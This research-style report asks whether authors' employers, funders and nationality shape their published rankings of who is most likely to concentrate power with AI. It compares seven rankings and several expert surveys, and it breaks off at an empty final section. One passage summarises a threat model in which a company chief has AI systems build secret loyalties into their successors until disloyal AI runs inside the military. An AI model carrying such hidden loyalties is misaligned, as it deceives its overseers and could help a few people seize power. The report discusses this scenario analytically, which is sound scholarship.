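# How authors' employers, funders and nationality affect whom they name as likely to concentrate power with AI

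## What these rankings are and how an author's position could affect them

Advanced AI could let a few people do things that now require the cooperation of many, such as running an army, watching a population or staffing a government. Writers on AI risk call this extreme power concentration, and they disagree about who is most likely to cause it. The usual candidates are the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), the US government, the heads of the companies that build the most capable AI models, and large technology companies in general. Many of these writers work for one of the candidates, take money from one, or are citizens of China or the United States, so a reader may reasonably wonder how much those connections affected their rankings.

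Two well-known answers conflict. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, puts the Chinese Communist Party first in order of severity, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large datacentres, and AI companies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a small research nonprofit in Oxford, instead names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and warns that they could seize power even in established democracies. Amodei runs one of the companies on his list and admits that including them is "somewhat awkward" for him. Forethought is funded by donations. Neither fact shows that either list is wrong.

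Some readers act on lists like these. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, ranks extreme power concentration second among the problems it wants them to work on, and Forethought reports that its own research was one of the main influences on that choice.

In this report, a *power concentrator* is a person, company or state that could use AI to gain power that others can no longer check. A *ranking* is any published statement, explicit or implied, of which power concentrators are the most worrying. Amodei gives an explicit ranking, while Forethought implies one, since singling out three kinds of people ranks everyone else below them even though the three are not ordered. An *author's position* means the author's employer, funders, investments and nationality (scholars also say "positionality"), not the author's opinion. An *AI lab* is a company that trains the most capable AI models,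 such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### Four groups of authors

*Defence-linked analysts* are employed or funded by a military, an intelligence agency or a company that sells to either. Analysts at many of the best-known Washington think tanks fit this definition. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that argues for American military restraint, counted $6.6 million in funding from Pentagon contractors to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and $1.4 billion from the US government to the RAND Corporation since 2019.

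*Lab-funded researchers* work for an AI lab, or take money from one or from people with a large stake in one. This group will probably grow. Amodei writes that Anthropic's staff have pledged to give away shares worth billions of dollars and that the company will match the gifts. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company also committed 5% of its shares in October 2026, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund that might make large donations to nonprofits. A nonprofit that accepted such a donation would join the group.

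*Academic critics* hold university posts and criticize the power of AI labs and large technology companies. A university salary does not make them independent of industry money, since *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes technology companies as a major source of funding for research on the effects of their products. *Authors outside the United States* have the least in common of any group. They include both a professor in Beijing and a civil servant in Brussels, who have no obvious reason to agree.

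The lab-funded and defence-linked groups overlap. Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, is also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which picks members of the company's board. The headline of *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) describes the trust as one that "controls" the board. Anthropic points out that trustees have no financial stake in the company, so Fontaine's tie is through his position, and a strict reader might leave him out of the lab-funded group. Amodei is arguably a clearer example of the overlap, because he is lab-funded and Anthropic was supplying AI to US defence and intelligence agencies when he wrote his essay, which makes him defence-linked too. If his job did affect his ranking, a reader couldn't tell from the label alone whether the influence came from the lab or from its government customers.

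### Four routes from position to ranking

Under *selection*, jobs, grants and audiences go to people who already held the view. Authors do some of the selecting themselves, by choosing whom to work for. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) studied this among psychologists who give expert evidence in American courts, where the sides are explicit. Neal asked 206 of them whose requests they would accept in death-penalty cases, and measured their support for the death penalty on a scale from 1 to 9. The 140 who would work for either side averaged 3.33, while the 18 who would work for the defence but refuse the prosecution averaged 2.04. Nobody would work for the prosecution but refuse the defence. The pool of experts available to defence lawyers therefore leaned their way before they hired anyone.

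Funders also choose whom to support. Forethought writes in the fundraising post *Forethought has room for more funding* that it mostly seeks money from "highly-aligned private donors". Such donors don't need to pressure anyone, because they can give to people they already agree with.

*Influence* means that a job, a grant or a government changes what a person believes or is willing to publish. Neal also describes the best-known demonstration, an experiment by Daniel Murrie and colleagues. They gave forensic experts the same offender files and led them to believe they were working on a real case, some for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution's experts gave the offenders higher risk scores, by as much as 0.85 of a standard deviation. Because the experimenters assigned the sides, selection cannot explain the gap. Murrie notes in the Association for Psychological Science's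 *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert showed it, so the average gap is a poor guide to any one author.

*Self-censorship* is the form of influence that changes what an author publishes but not what the author believes. The author still thinks that the funder or the government belongs on the list, but leaves it off. Amodei describes something similar in his own industry. He links technology companies' reluctance to criticise the US government to the financial interests they now share with it, and adds that many people have advised Anthropic to stop contradicting government policy in case the company suffers for it. Egeland and Pelopidas, in *No such thing as a free donation?*, found self-censorship at foreign-policy think tanks that take money from governments and companies with an interest in nuclear weapons. Nearly all of the nine analysts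 they interviewed admitted to it. One former grant manager at a foreign ministry described the threat of no further grants as the ministry's main deterrent. Egeland and Pelopidas chose their interviewees to find out how the pressure works, so their results can't be used to estimate how common self-censorship is in the profession.

The last route, *access to different information*, involves no bias. Lab employees see unreleased models and records of how people use the released ones. Intelligence analysts read secret reports. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) stresses how much industry gains from its data on real use, though the experts on AI safety and ethics interviewed for it had doubts about the neutrality of industry research. Even public information spreads unevenly. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which analyzed about 49,800 papers, found that industry-funded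 work draws less and less on research that industry did not fund.

### One pattern, several discounts

Suppose 20 of 100 researchers work at AI labs, and all 20 rank the labs low on a list of who is likely to concentrate power with AI. Of the 80 who work elsewhere, 40 rank the labs low and 40 rank them high. Employer and opinion are clearly correlated in this example, but how much should a reader discount what the 20 write?

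How much weight the lab employees' agreement deserves depends on how it arose. Perhaps, before the labs hired anyone, 60 of the 100 authors ranked the labs low, and the labs then hired 20 of those 60. This would be pure selection. Nobody changed their mind, so each employee's argument is as strong as it was before the hire. The employees' unanimity reflects only the hiring, so the relevant count is the original split of 60 to 40.

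Or perhaps opinion was evenly split at first, the labs hired ten people from each side, and the ten who had ranked the labs high changed their minds because their view was uncomfortable to hold at work. This is influence, and it is a reason to discount the statement itself. A lab employee would end up ranking the labs low whether or not the labs were dangerous, so the statement's *likelihood ratio*, meaning how much more probable the statement is if true than if false, is close to 1. Such a statement should hardly change a reader's mind.

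If the ten people in that second story had instead changed their minds because they saw safeguards inside the labs that outsiders cannot see, every number would be the same, but the reader should then move towards the insiders' view.

If the ten censored themselves instead, they would keep their old view but publish nothing on the subject, so every ranking published from the labs would still place the labs low. A reader could take those rankings as sincere, but would be wrong to read the ten's silence as agreement.

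Real groups surely mix all of these, so an author's job at a lab is a reason to consider discounting their ranking, but it isn't enough to settle whether to do so.

### Where in a ranking position can act

To rank who is likely to concentrate power with AI, an author has to choose a question, decide how much each criterion counts, and judge the facts. The author's employer, funders or nationality can affect any of these steps.

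Rankings can differ because they answer different questions. Forethought asks who could stage a coup, which is something a person or small group does to a state. Amodei asks who could use AI to wield or seize power, at home or abroad, so a party that already rules a large country can rank first. This difference explains some of the conflict between the two lists. An author who would rather not discuss an employer may also be able to choose a question that leaves it out, without writing anything false about it.

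The criteria leave more room for an author's position to affect the ranking. Amodei worries about those with the most access to AI, those who start with the most political power, and those with a history of repression. The CCP is a concern on all three criteria, while an AI lab has no comparable history of repression. If access to AI were the only criterion, the labs would be at or near the top. Amodei doesn't say how much weight each criterion should get, and it is hard to see what observation could show that one weighting is correct.

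An experiment suggests that people's position can change which evidence they stress without changing their conclusion. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse, and randomly told them that they were working for the defence, for the accessory prosecution or for the court. Their final ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly, but those on the defence side put more emphasis on points that undermined the allegation. Half of the participants used a technique designed for intelligence analysts, which sets each piece of evidence against every rival hypothesis in a grid, and it made no significant difference. This was a mock case, done for a voucher worth a few euros, and a career is a much stronger incentive. Still, comparing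 only the top name on each list could miss this kind of effect.

Authors also disagree about facts, such as whether the lack of an army would hold a company back. Amodei thinks that AI companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or at least very suspicious. Forethought argues that a chief executive could direct AI systems to build secret loyalties into their successors, without any other human knowing, until disloyal systems were running inside the military. Evidence could in principle settle the matter, for example evidence on how reliably auditors can detect a hidden loyalty, but there is little of it at present. This matters because nearly every forecast about who will seize power with AI is ambiguous, and earlier forensic research that Otzipka and Volbert review found that experts sided with their employers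 particularly in ambiguous cases.

### What would count as evidence

All four routes could produce a correlation between employer and ranking, so such a correlation cannot show that position changed anyone's judgement. Two kinds of observation would be better evidence.

An author's position could change how they judge the same facts. If authors from different groups read the same scenario, answer the same question and still disagree along group lines, the choice of question and the facts in the scenario can't be the cause. But the people in each group may have already differed before they joined. Murrie and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning experts to sides, but nobody can randomly assign researchers to AI labs, let alone to countries.

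The other kind of evidence is a change in an author's views after a change of job or funder. Following one author over time rules out differences between people, but it doesn't separate influence from access, because a new employee gets the salary and the inside knowledge in the same week. Departures are more informative than arrivals because someone who leaves a lab loses the salary but keeps the knowledge. If their old view comes back, the salary or the company of colleagues was probably the cause of the earlier change. However, a former employee who still owns shares still has a financial interest in the lab, and some people leave because they had already changed their minds. Nationality rarely changes, so for authors outside the United States most of the evidence has to come from comparisons in which everyone judges the same facts.

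## Published rankings set beside their authors' positions

Seven rankings published between 2024 and 2026 differ in whom they put first. Two start with the Chinese Communist Party and two with large technology companies. One starts with rival states, one with a few countries and companies that keep AI to themselves, and one with the people who run AI projects and governments. Most authors rank only in passing, while arguing for a policy, so readers often have to infer their criteria from their reasons.

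### Rankings that start with states

Amodei's January 2026 ranking is the most explicit. It has four places, in order of severity, and uses three criteria: access to AI, existing political power and a history of repression.

Amodei ranks China first because it is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies competitive in AI come next because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army and intelligence services on its own citizens. Non-democratic countries with large datacentres are third. Most of them can't build frontier models, but they could seize the datacentres on their soil and run other people's models there. AI companies are fourth because they have the models, the datacentres and, in some cases, daily contact with tens or hundreds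 of millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash. Amodei's own company is in the fourth category, a placement his critics dispute, and his country is in the second, although he doesn't name it there.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) also puts the CCP first. It made the case for a race with China to a wide audience in Washington and Silicon Valley. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage. He thought China could get there first by stealing the American labs' secrets and building power plants and datacentres faster. He also argued that a dictator with superintelligence could police a whole population with machines that never disobey. He expected the US government to take control of the American effort, and he preferred that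 to leaving it with startup chief executives.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, two months before the essay came out. He disclosed on the essay's website that he had worked there and had just founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI. His first backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe. The firm's fund, also called Situational Awareness, grew mostly after the essay had made him famous. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had invested in chipmakers, power companies and a few startups, including Anthropic.

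Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, worry about rival states, rogue actors and AI that nobody controls. They judge states mainly by whether an AI project would upset the balance of power and make a war between great powers more likely. A democracy can fail that test as easily as a dictatorship, and they criticise the idea of an American bid for a monopoly on superintelligence. Their list therefore includes their own country, which a ranking by type of government might leave out.

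Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hold unusually varied positions for co-authors of one paper. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes Hendrycks as director of the Center, a nonprofit, Schmidt as a former chief executive of Google, and Wang as chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. Hendrycks also advises Scale AI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, according to the podcast No Priors, and has reportedly taken a token salary of one dollar from each. In the month the paper appeared, Scale AI announced in *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) that it had a prime contract from the US Defense Innovation Unit to bring AI into military planning, so Wang, at least, was a defence-linked analyst when he signed the paper.

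The Chinese text is a speech that Premier Li Qiang gave at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, in which he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Li didn't name the United States, but he complained about the short supply of AI chips, which American export controls restrict. He judged the danger by who gets shut out of the technology, and by that standard a government that surveils its own citizens isn't a concern. Li heads the government that Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear most, and no Chinese premier could have listed the CCP as a threat, whatever he privately thought.

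### Rankings that start with insiders or companies

Forethought does not rank leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials overall, but its three risk factors imply a partial ranking. The first is an AI workforce that obeys one person. The most worrying case is a head of state who pushes for military AI that puts his orders above the law. The second is AI with secret loyalties. Government officials or foreign adversaries could plant these, but Forethought thinks leaders inside AI projects pose the greatest risk. The third is exclusive access to the most capable systems, which either a chief executive or an official could demand.

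Forethought applies this analysis to democracies and autocracies alike. It doesn't treat China as a special case, but it notes that a coup in the country leading in AI, currently the United States and possibly China in future, could let the plotters control the rest of the world. A commenter on one of Forethought's fundraising pages asked what evidence there was for how likely the threats are relative to each other, a fair question that also applies to the other six rankings.

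Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) wrote *Artificial Power* for the AI Now Institute, an American research and advocacy group. They start with large technology companies and name Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as the key players, though they note that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on larger companies for backing. They attribute these firms' power to control of data, computing infrastructure and money, which lets them outspend or buy any competitor. Someone can rank by these criteria without believing that superintelligence is coming, or even that AI works well, and the three authors say that it often doesn't work well.

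Brennan and her colleagues treat the Chinese state mainly as a threat that the industry invokes. The AI Now Institute had already argued in an earlier text that companies and national security officials use the race with China to resist regulation. Brennan and her colleagues are open about their position, addressing the first sentence of their summary to "those of us broadly engaged in challenging corporate consolidation". Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the institute in 2017 while working at Microsoft and Google respectively, so its hostility to those companies is not that of an outsider.

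In *EuroStack* (2025), Francesca Bria, Paul Timmers and Fausto Gernone argue that Europe depends on foreign companies, most of them American, for more than 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure. They examine who owns each layer of the technology, from chips and cloud computing to AI, and propose investing about €300 billion in European alternatives over ten years. The report's publisher, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, is a German foundation with a large stake in the media group Bertelsmann, whose broadcaster RTL competes with American platforms for advertising.

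### Who pays Forethought

Forethought names the heads of AI labs as likely to concentrate power, and people with money in those labs also donate in its field, so its funding deserves a closer look than the others'. When it launched, it had enough money from two wealthy, unnamed donors to last until about March 2026. It was seeking another $1–2 million, partly to depend less on those two. Its *About us* page credits private individuals. *Research on how to navigate the transition*, its fundraising page on the donation platform Manifund, reports $5.2 million in 12 months from private donors and institutions. That is roughly a year's costs, since Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a 2026 budget of $4.1 million, or $5.1 million with expansion.

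One named contributor to Forethought, Neel Nanda, works at an AI lab. Forethought's *Donate* page describes him as a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. He directed a grant to Forethought from a budget that Manifund lets him distribute, and the money wasn't DeepMind's. Nanda wrote that he hadn't engaged much with Forethought's research and was relying on people he respects. He also gave a minor reason to spend his budget now, which was that a lot of money from Anthropic employees might be coming to the field.

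Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest grantmaker in the area, recommends Forethought to other donors but hasn't funded it. Most of the money it distributes comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In a reply under *Forethought has room for more funding*, Forethought's director said that the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, didn't consider Forethought a good fit, and that he couldn't speak to its reasons.

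Forethought discloses that Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote its report on AI-enabled coups, did most of the research while they worked at Open Philanthropy. Their salaries during that research, which examined how the head of an AI lab could seize a country, came largely from Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic who held a stake in the company. By a strict reading they were lab-funded researchers, though few readers would guess this from the report's conclusions. Forethought's link to Open Philanthropy is older than the report. Open Philanthropy's *Forethought Foundation* page records a grant of £278,488 to Forethought's predecessor for academic research on global priorities.

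### The seven rankings side by side

The third column gives criteria in the authors' terms where they state them and otherwise as their arguments imply them.

| Author | Named first | Criteria | Where the author's employer, funder and country appear | Interests disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | CCP | Access to AI, political power, history of repression | AI companies fourth; the US falls under democracies, second | Calls it awkward to list AI companies as the head of one; says Anthropic supplies US defence and intelligence agencies |
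| Forethought, April 2025 | Leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, unordered | Ability to command loyal AI, plant secret loyalties or keep the best AI to oneself | Heads of labs are on the list, including Anthropic, in which the authors' former funder invested; the UK gets no separate place | Two authors' earlier jobs at Open Philanthropy |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Rival states | Effect on the balance of power; ease of misuse by rogue actors | An American bid for monopoly draws criticism; Scale AI is not a named threat | The Center for AI Safety gives the authors' posts; Scale AI announced its military contract separately |
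| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | CCP | Ability to steal or outbuild; dictatorship | The US government is the preferred guardian; labs draw criticism for weak security | Former job at OpenAI; his new investment firm |
| Brennan and colleagues, June 2025 | Large technology companies | Control of data, computing and money | The AI Now Institute is not a candidate; American companies lead the list | Their commitment to fighting corporate concentration |
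| Li, July 2025 | A few countries and companies, unnamed | Exclusion of others from AI | China appears only among the excluded | His office |
| Bria, Timmers and Gernone, 2025 | Foreign technology companies, mostly American | Ownership of each layer of technology | European companies are the remedy | The foundation that published the report |

Five of the seven texts make their authors' jobs or commitments obvious, either on the page or on the accompanying website, but disclosure about money is patchy. Readers can learn little from an office or job title about who would gain if they accepted the ranking. Aschenbrenner comes closest to telling them because he mentions his investment firm, but he couldn't have disclosed in 2024 what the fund would own a year later.

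### How weights alone can reverse a ranking

Two authors can agree on every fact in the table's third column and still produce opposite lists. Suppose they score four actors from 0 to 10 on Amodei's three criteria and agree on every score. The scores below are invented and don't describe any real government or company.

| Actor (invented scores) | Access to AI | Political power | History of repression | Total, equal weights | Total, 80% on access |
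|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling party of a one-party state | 4 | 9 | 9 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| Elected government | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Large technology company | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| AI lab | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4.0 | 8.2 |

Each total is a weighted average, and the two authors agree on the scores but weight them differently. The first author weights the three criteria equally, so the ruling party gets (4 + 9 + 9) ÷ 3 = 7.3 and the lab gets (10 + 2 + 0) ÷ 3 = 4.0. The second author thinks access to AI matters most and gives it 80% of the weight, with 10% for each of the others. This reverses the order, because the ruling party now gets 0.8 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.1 × 9 = 5.0 and the lab gets 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.2.

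A smaller change is enough to move the lab. If the other two criteria split the remaining weight equally, the lab ranks last when access gets 49% and first when it gets 58%. Nobody can measure the right weight to within nine percentage points. An author who works at a lab could settle on 49%, and a critic of the labs on 58%, without either noticing that they had made a choice.

The rule for combining the scores also affects the ranking. If an actor needs all three advantages to seize power, multiplying the scores makes more sense than averaging them, and the ruling party gets 324 while the lab gets zero. If any one advantage is enough, only an actor's highest score counts, and the lab comes first with 10. Amodei's language fits both rules. He joins his criteria with "or", as though one were enough, but explains China's place by saying it is the country that most combines AI capability, autocracy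 and surveillance. Requiring all three fits his order much better. It is also a defensible view of how dictatorships work, so his use of it is weak evidence of bias.

A reader can check how much the weights affect a ranking by varying them. In the invented example, the ruling party stays first as long as access gets no more than half the weight, so two people who stay within that limit will agree on first place even if they choose different weights. None of the seven rankings comes with numerical weights, so a reader would have to guess the author's weights before running this check.

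Unusual weights can also come from what an author knows. Someone who has watched a lab struggle to get a model to do ordinary office work may doubt that access to AI would give anyone control of a country. A former official who has seen how quickly a government can repurpose a surveillance system may give governments more weight.

### Which rankings suit their authors

Four of the seven rankings fit their authors' interests reasonably well. Li's is the clearest case, because he leaves out his own government and objects to restrictions that hold it back. *EuroStack* recommends large investments in European companies, and its publisher's media group competes with the American companies the paper warns about.

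On balance, Amodei's ranking also fits his position. He puts a foreign government at the top and his own industry at the bottom, and he recommends a ban on selling chips to China that would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Parts of his list don't fit, and a chief executive who cared only about Anthropic's sales would have left them out. He says that governments like the one that buys from Anthropic could use AI against their own citizens, and he asks for more scrutiny of companies like his.

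Aschenbrenner's ranking fits his fund's interests, since a United States that believes it must outbuild the CCP will buy a lot of chips and electricity. This does not show that he wrote the essay to sell the fund. Someone who sincerely expected superintelligence within a few years would have made the same investments, which pay off if AI spending rises for any reason, including reasons unrelated to China. His complaints about security at the labs could reflect what he saw at OpenAI or a grudge against the company for firing him.

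Only Forethought's ranking goes against an identifiable financial interest. Davidson and Finnveden named lab chiefs as possible coup leaders while an investor in a lab was paying most of their wages. How much credit they deserve for this depends on how much they risked, which seems to be very little. Open Philanthropy employed them to do this kind of research and, under its new name, still recommends Forethought to donors. Forethought also advises staff at frontier AI companies, some of whom publicly praise its work, so the people it warns about evidently don't treat it as an enemy.

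The other two are unclear. *Superintelligence Strategy* fits Scale AI's business to the extent that fear of rival states leads to military contracts. But an American crash programme to build superintelligence would presumably need a lot of training data, and Wang signed a paper that criticises the bid for monopoly such a programme would serve. Brennan and her colleagues have an obvious interest in their cause, since an institute that campaigns against large technology companies needs people to think those companies are dangerous. Forethought has the same kind of interest, since its appeal for $3.9 million lists follow-on work on AI-enabled coups first among the work it would fund. Nearly every organisation that works on a problem benefits when people take the problem seriously, so readers can't use this interest to tell a biased ranking from an accurate one.

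A determined critic could move most of these rankings to a different group. Amodei has an employer, customers, shares and a nationality, and at least one of these would fit almost any ranking he gave. If he had put AI companies first, the critic could have said he wanted regulation that would burden smaller competitors. The comparison is a fair test only if critics state, before reading the list, which interest counts and which ranking they expect it to produce.

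### What seven texts can't establish

Four of the seven rankings fit their authors' interests, but that share can't be used to estimate how often rankings do so in general, because these texts are unrepresentative. They are well known, and famous authors tend to hold strong views. They also disagree with each other, and a set that covers the main camps will contain self-interested rankings from each. The count would change if a Chinese dissident replaced Li, or if an engineer who had just resigned from a lab replaced Amodei.

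The most suggestive pattern is that no author ranks their own employer first, but hardly any of them could have. An investment fund, a small nonprofit and an advocacy institute could not plausibly seize a country. Only Amodei and Li work for one of the four usual candidates (the CCP, the US government, the heads of AI labs and large technology companies). If each had picked one of those four at random, the chance that neither would have picked their own employer is ¾ × ¾, or about 56%. Self-interest may well explain what they wrote, but this pattern is not evidence of it, because it would occur by chance more often than not.

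Seven texts are too few to separate the effects of the different parts of an author's position. Amodei is at once an American, a lab's chief executive, a shareholder and a supplier to the US military. Wang offers a partial comparison, because he also ran an American company that supplied the military, but it wasn't an AI lab. However, he signed his ranking with two co-authors who had other jobs, so the differences between that list and Amodei's may have nothing to do with running a lab. The texts also cover different questions, with Li's about access to technology and Forethought's about coups.

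A single text can still refute a claim about everyone with a given employer or nationality. Amodei's list shows that the head of an AI lab will sometimes name AI labs as a danger. Aschenbrenner, who is German, wanted the US government to control superintelligence at a time when a German foundation was paying for a plan to make Europe less dependent on American technology.

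## Surveys of experts by employer and country

The seven published rankings answer different questions, so it is hard to tell how much their authors disagree. A survey avoids this problem by putting the same question to many people. Three surveys of AI experts, carried out in 2019, 2024 and 2025, give some idea of how well an expert's employer or country predicts whom the expert distrusts. They are indirect evidence about rankings because none of them asked who would use AI to seize power.

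### University and company experts in the United States

The clearest split by employer is in Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Between August and October 2024, Pew, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 people living in the United States who had written papers for or spoken at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. Of those who worked at a college or university, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked at private companies.

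Academics may simply trust large institutions less than company experts do. Pew also asked about confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 56% of university experts and 48% of company experts had little or none. If that 8-point gap reflects a general difference in trust, the same difference would explain 8 points of the 21-point gap on companies, leaving 13 unexplained.

Gender could account for a little more of the gap. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country, and the women may be more likely than the men to work at universities. But even if women were also 27 percentage points more likely than men to distrust companies, the share of women would have to be 78 points higher at universities than at companies to produce a 21-point gap.

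University experts distrusted companies slightly more than the government (60% against 56%), while company experts distrusted the government more than companies (48% against 39%). University experts distrusted both more than company experts did. The comparison between companies and the government is only rough, because one question is about whether companies would behave responsibly and the other is mostly about whether the government is competent.

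The "private company" category also covers much more than AI labs, so someone who builds fraud detectors for a bank counts the same as someone who trains models at OpenAI. An expert may doubt that companies will protect personal data without thinking that any of them could take over a country. Pew had too few respondents from government and nonprofits to report their answers separately, so its figures can't be used to compare defence-linked analysts or organisations like Forethought with anyone else.

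Even so, an expert's employer was a fairly weak predictor of their opinion, since nearly four in ten experts who worked for companies had little confidence in companies.

### Trust in named companies and governments

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked about specific companies and governments by name. The survey is dated, since they ran it in September and October 2019, before Anthropic existed and three years before ChatGPT came out. They emailed 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, the two largest general conferences on machine learning, and 524 answered at least some of the questions.

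Each researcher saw five organisations picked at random from a longer list. They were told to assume that each organisation could strongly shape advanced AI, and rated how much they trusted it to act in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). This is closer to power concentration than Pew's question, because it is about how an organisation would use power it is assumed to have.

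The table gives average ratings for some of the organisations, by where the researchers took their first degree and by where they worked. Each average is based on between 9 and 99 answers. Researchers who worked in both universities and industry count in both columns.

| Organisation | First degree in US | First degree in China | First degree in Europe | Works at a university | Works in industry |
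|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | 0.14 | 1.30 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| US government | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Baidu | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Facebook | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Google | 1.41 | 1.71 | 1.12 | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| DeepMind | 1.31 | 1.60 | 1.47 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| OpenAI | 1.44 | 1.81 | 1.36 | 1.55 | 1.21 |

The largest gap in trust is over the Chinese government, which researchers with American degrees rated at 0.14 and those with Chinese degrees at 1.30. Researchers with American degrees also gave lower ratings to the Chinese military (0.27, compared with 1.01) and to three Chinese technology companies taken together (0.46, compared with 1.29). Zhang and colleagues found that all of these differences were significant.

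Researchers with Chinese degrees trusted the US government about as much as those with American degrees did, and they trusted Western technology companies more (1.56 against 1.16). Both groups trusted Western companies more than Chinese ones, by about 0.3 points among the Chinese-trained researchers and 0.7 among the American-trained.

Some of this difference may come from how people use a rating scale. Across all the organisations, researchers with American degrees gave ratings about 0.36 lower than those with Chinese degrees. But the gap in ratings of the Chinese government is 1.16, so roughly 0.8 would remain after subtracting the general difference.

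Only 14 researchers with Chinese degrees and 27 with American ones rated the Chinese government, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though it is much too large to be due to chance. Very few respondents worked in China, so political limits on speech there are a less likely explanation for the gap than they would be in a survey of researchers in Beijing.

### Employer in the 2019 survey

In the 2019 survey, researchers in industry trusted the seven Western companies on the list slightly less than university researchers did, with average scores of 1.09 and 1.20. This differs from the pattern that Pew found five years later. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether type of employer predicted how much researchers trusted the organisations overall, and found no significant association. The country where someone worked made no significant difference either, but the country of their first degree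 did.

The difference in wording may explain some of the conflict. A DeepMind employee who rates Facebook is judging a competitor, but may well think of colleagues when answering Pew's question about "U.S. companies". The samples also differ. Zhang's industry researchers published at academic conferences, and some also had university posts, while Pew invited people from conferences on business and policy. Opinion may also have changed, since the companies had far more money at stake in 2024. Two surveys are too few to show which of these mattered most.

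Industry researchers trusted the US military more than university researchers did (1.00 against 0.54). The gap is about twice its standard error, but it is based on only 58 answers. The survey also asked about 21 organisations, so a few gaps of this size could easily arise by chance.

### Amodei's order and his profession's

The researchers surveyed in 2019 distrusted the usual candidates in much the same order as Amodei, who ranks the Chinese Communist Party first and AI companies last. In four of the table's five columns, the Chinese government is the least trusted of these candidates, the US government is next, and Google, DeepMind and OpenAI are the most trusted. Facebook is the exception among the companies. Researchers with Chinese degrees trusted the US government less than the Chinese government, but the difference is within the margin of error, and they also trusted Google, DeepMind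 and OpenAI more than either government.

University researchers gave the same ranking as Amodei before Anthropic was founded, and most of them had no lab to defend. This weakens the case that running Anthropic produced his ranking. He may hold it because it is the common opinion in his profession.

However, machine-learning researchers may have interests of their own, since even those at universities look to these companies for jobs and money. Studies of funded research give some idea of how much that matters. OpenAI received the highest rating of any company in 2019, perhaps partly because it had only just stopped being a pure nonprofit. By 2024, Pew's university experts no longer had more confidence in companies than in the government, so Amodei's ordering may be less typical of academics now.

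### Rivalry and surveillance

Zhang and colleagues also asked how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage various problems carefully over the next ten years, again on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers with Chinese degrees rated reducing the risks of US-China competition over AI at 2.26, those with American degrees at 1.90 and those with European degrees at 1.59.

The gap between the Chinese and American groups was not statistically significant, since only 17 researchers with Chinese degrees answered. The gap between the Chinese and European groups was about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The gap between the American and European groups fell just short of significance. People who studied anywhere in Asia averaged 1.84, which implies about 1.6 for those who studied in Asia outside China. Researchers from China and the United States may therefore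 take the rivalry between the two countries more seriously than others do, although the samples are too small to be sure.

A high rating here could come from a researcher who fears the other country or from one who thinks American export controls are the problem. A low rating is also ambiguous, because some respondents may have thought the risks were real but doubted that companies and governments could reduce them.

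A question about AI-assisted surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties has more to do with how states concentrate power. The order reversed on this question: respondents with European degrees averaged 2.81, those with American degrees 2.50 and those with Chinese degrees 2.10. The difference between the European and Chinese groups is about four times its standard error. Premier Li and Amodei differ over surveillance in the same way.

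### How the American public differs

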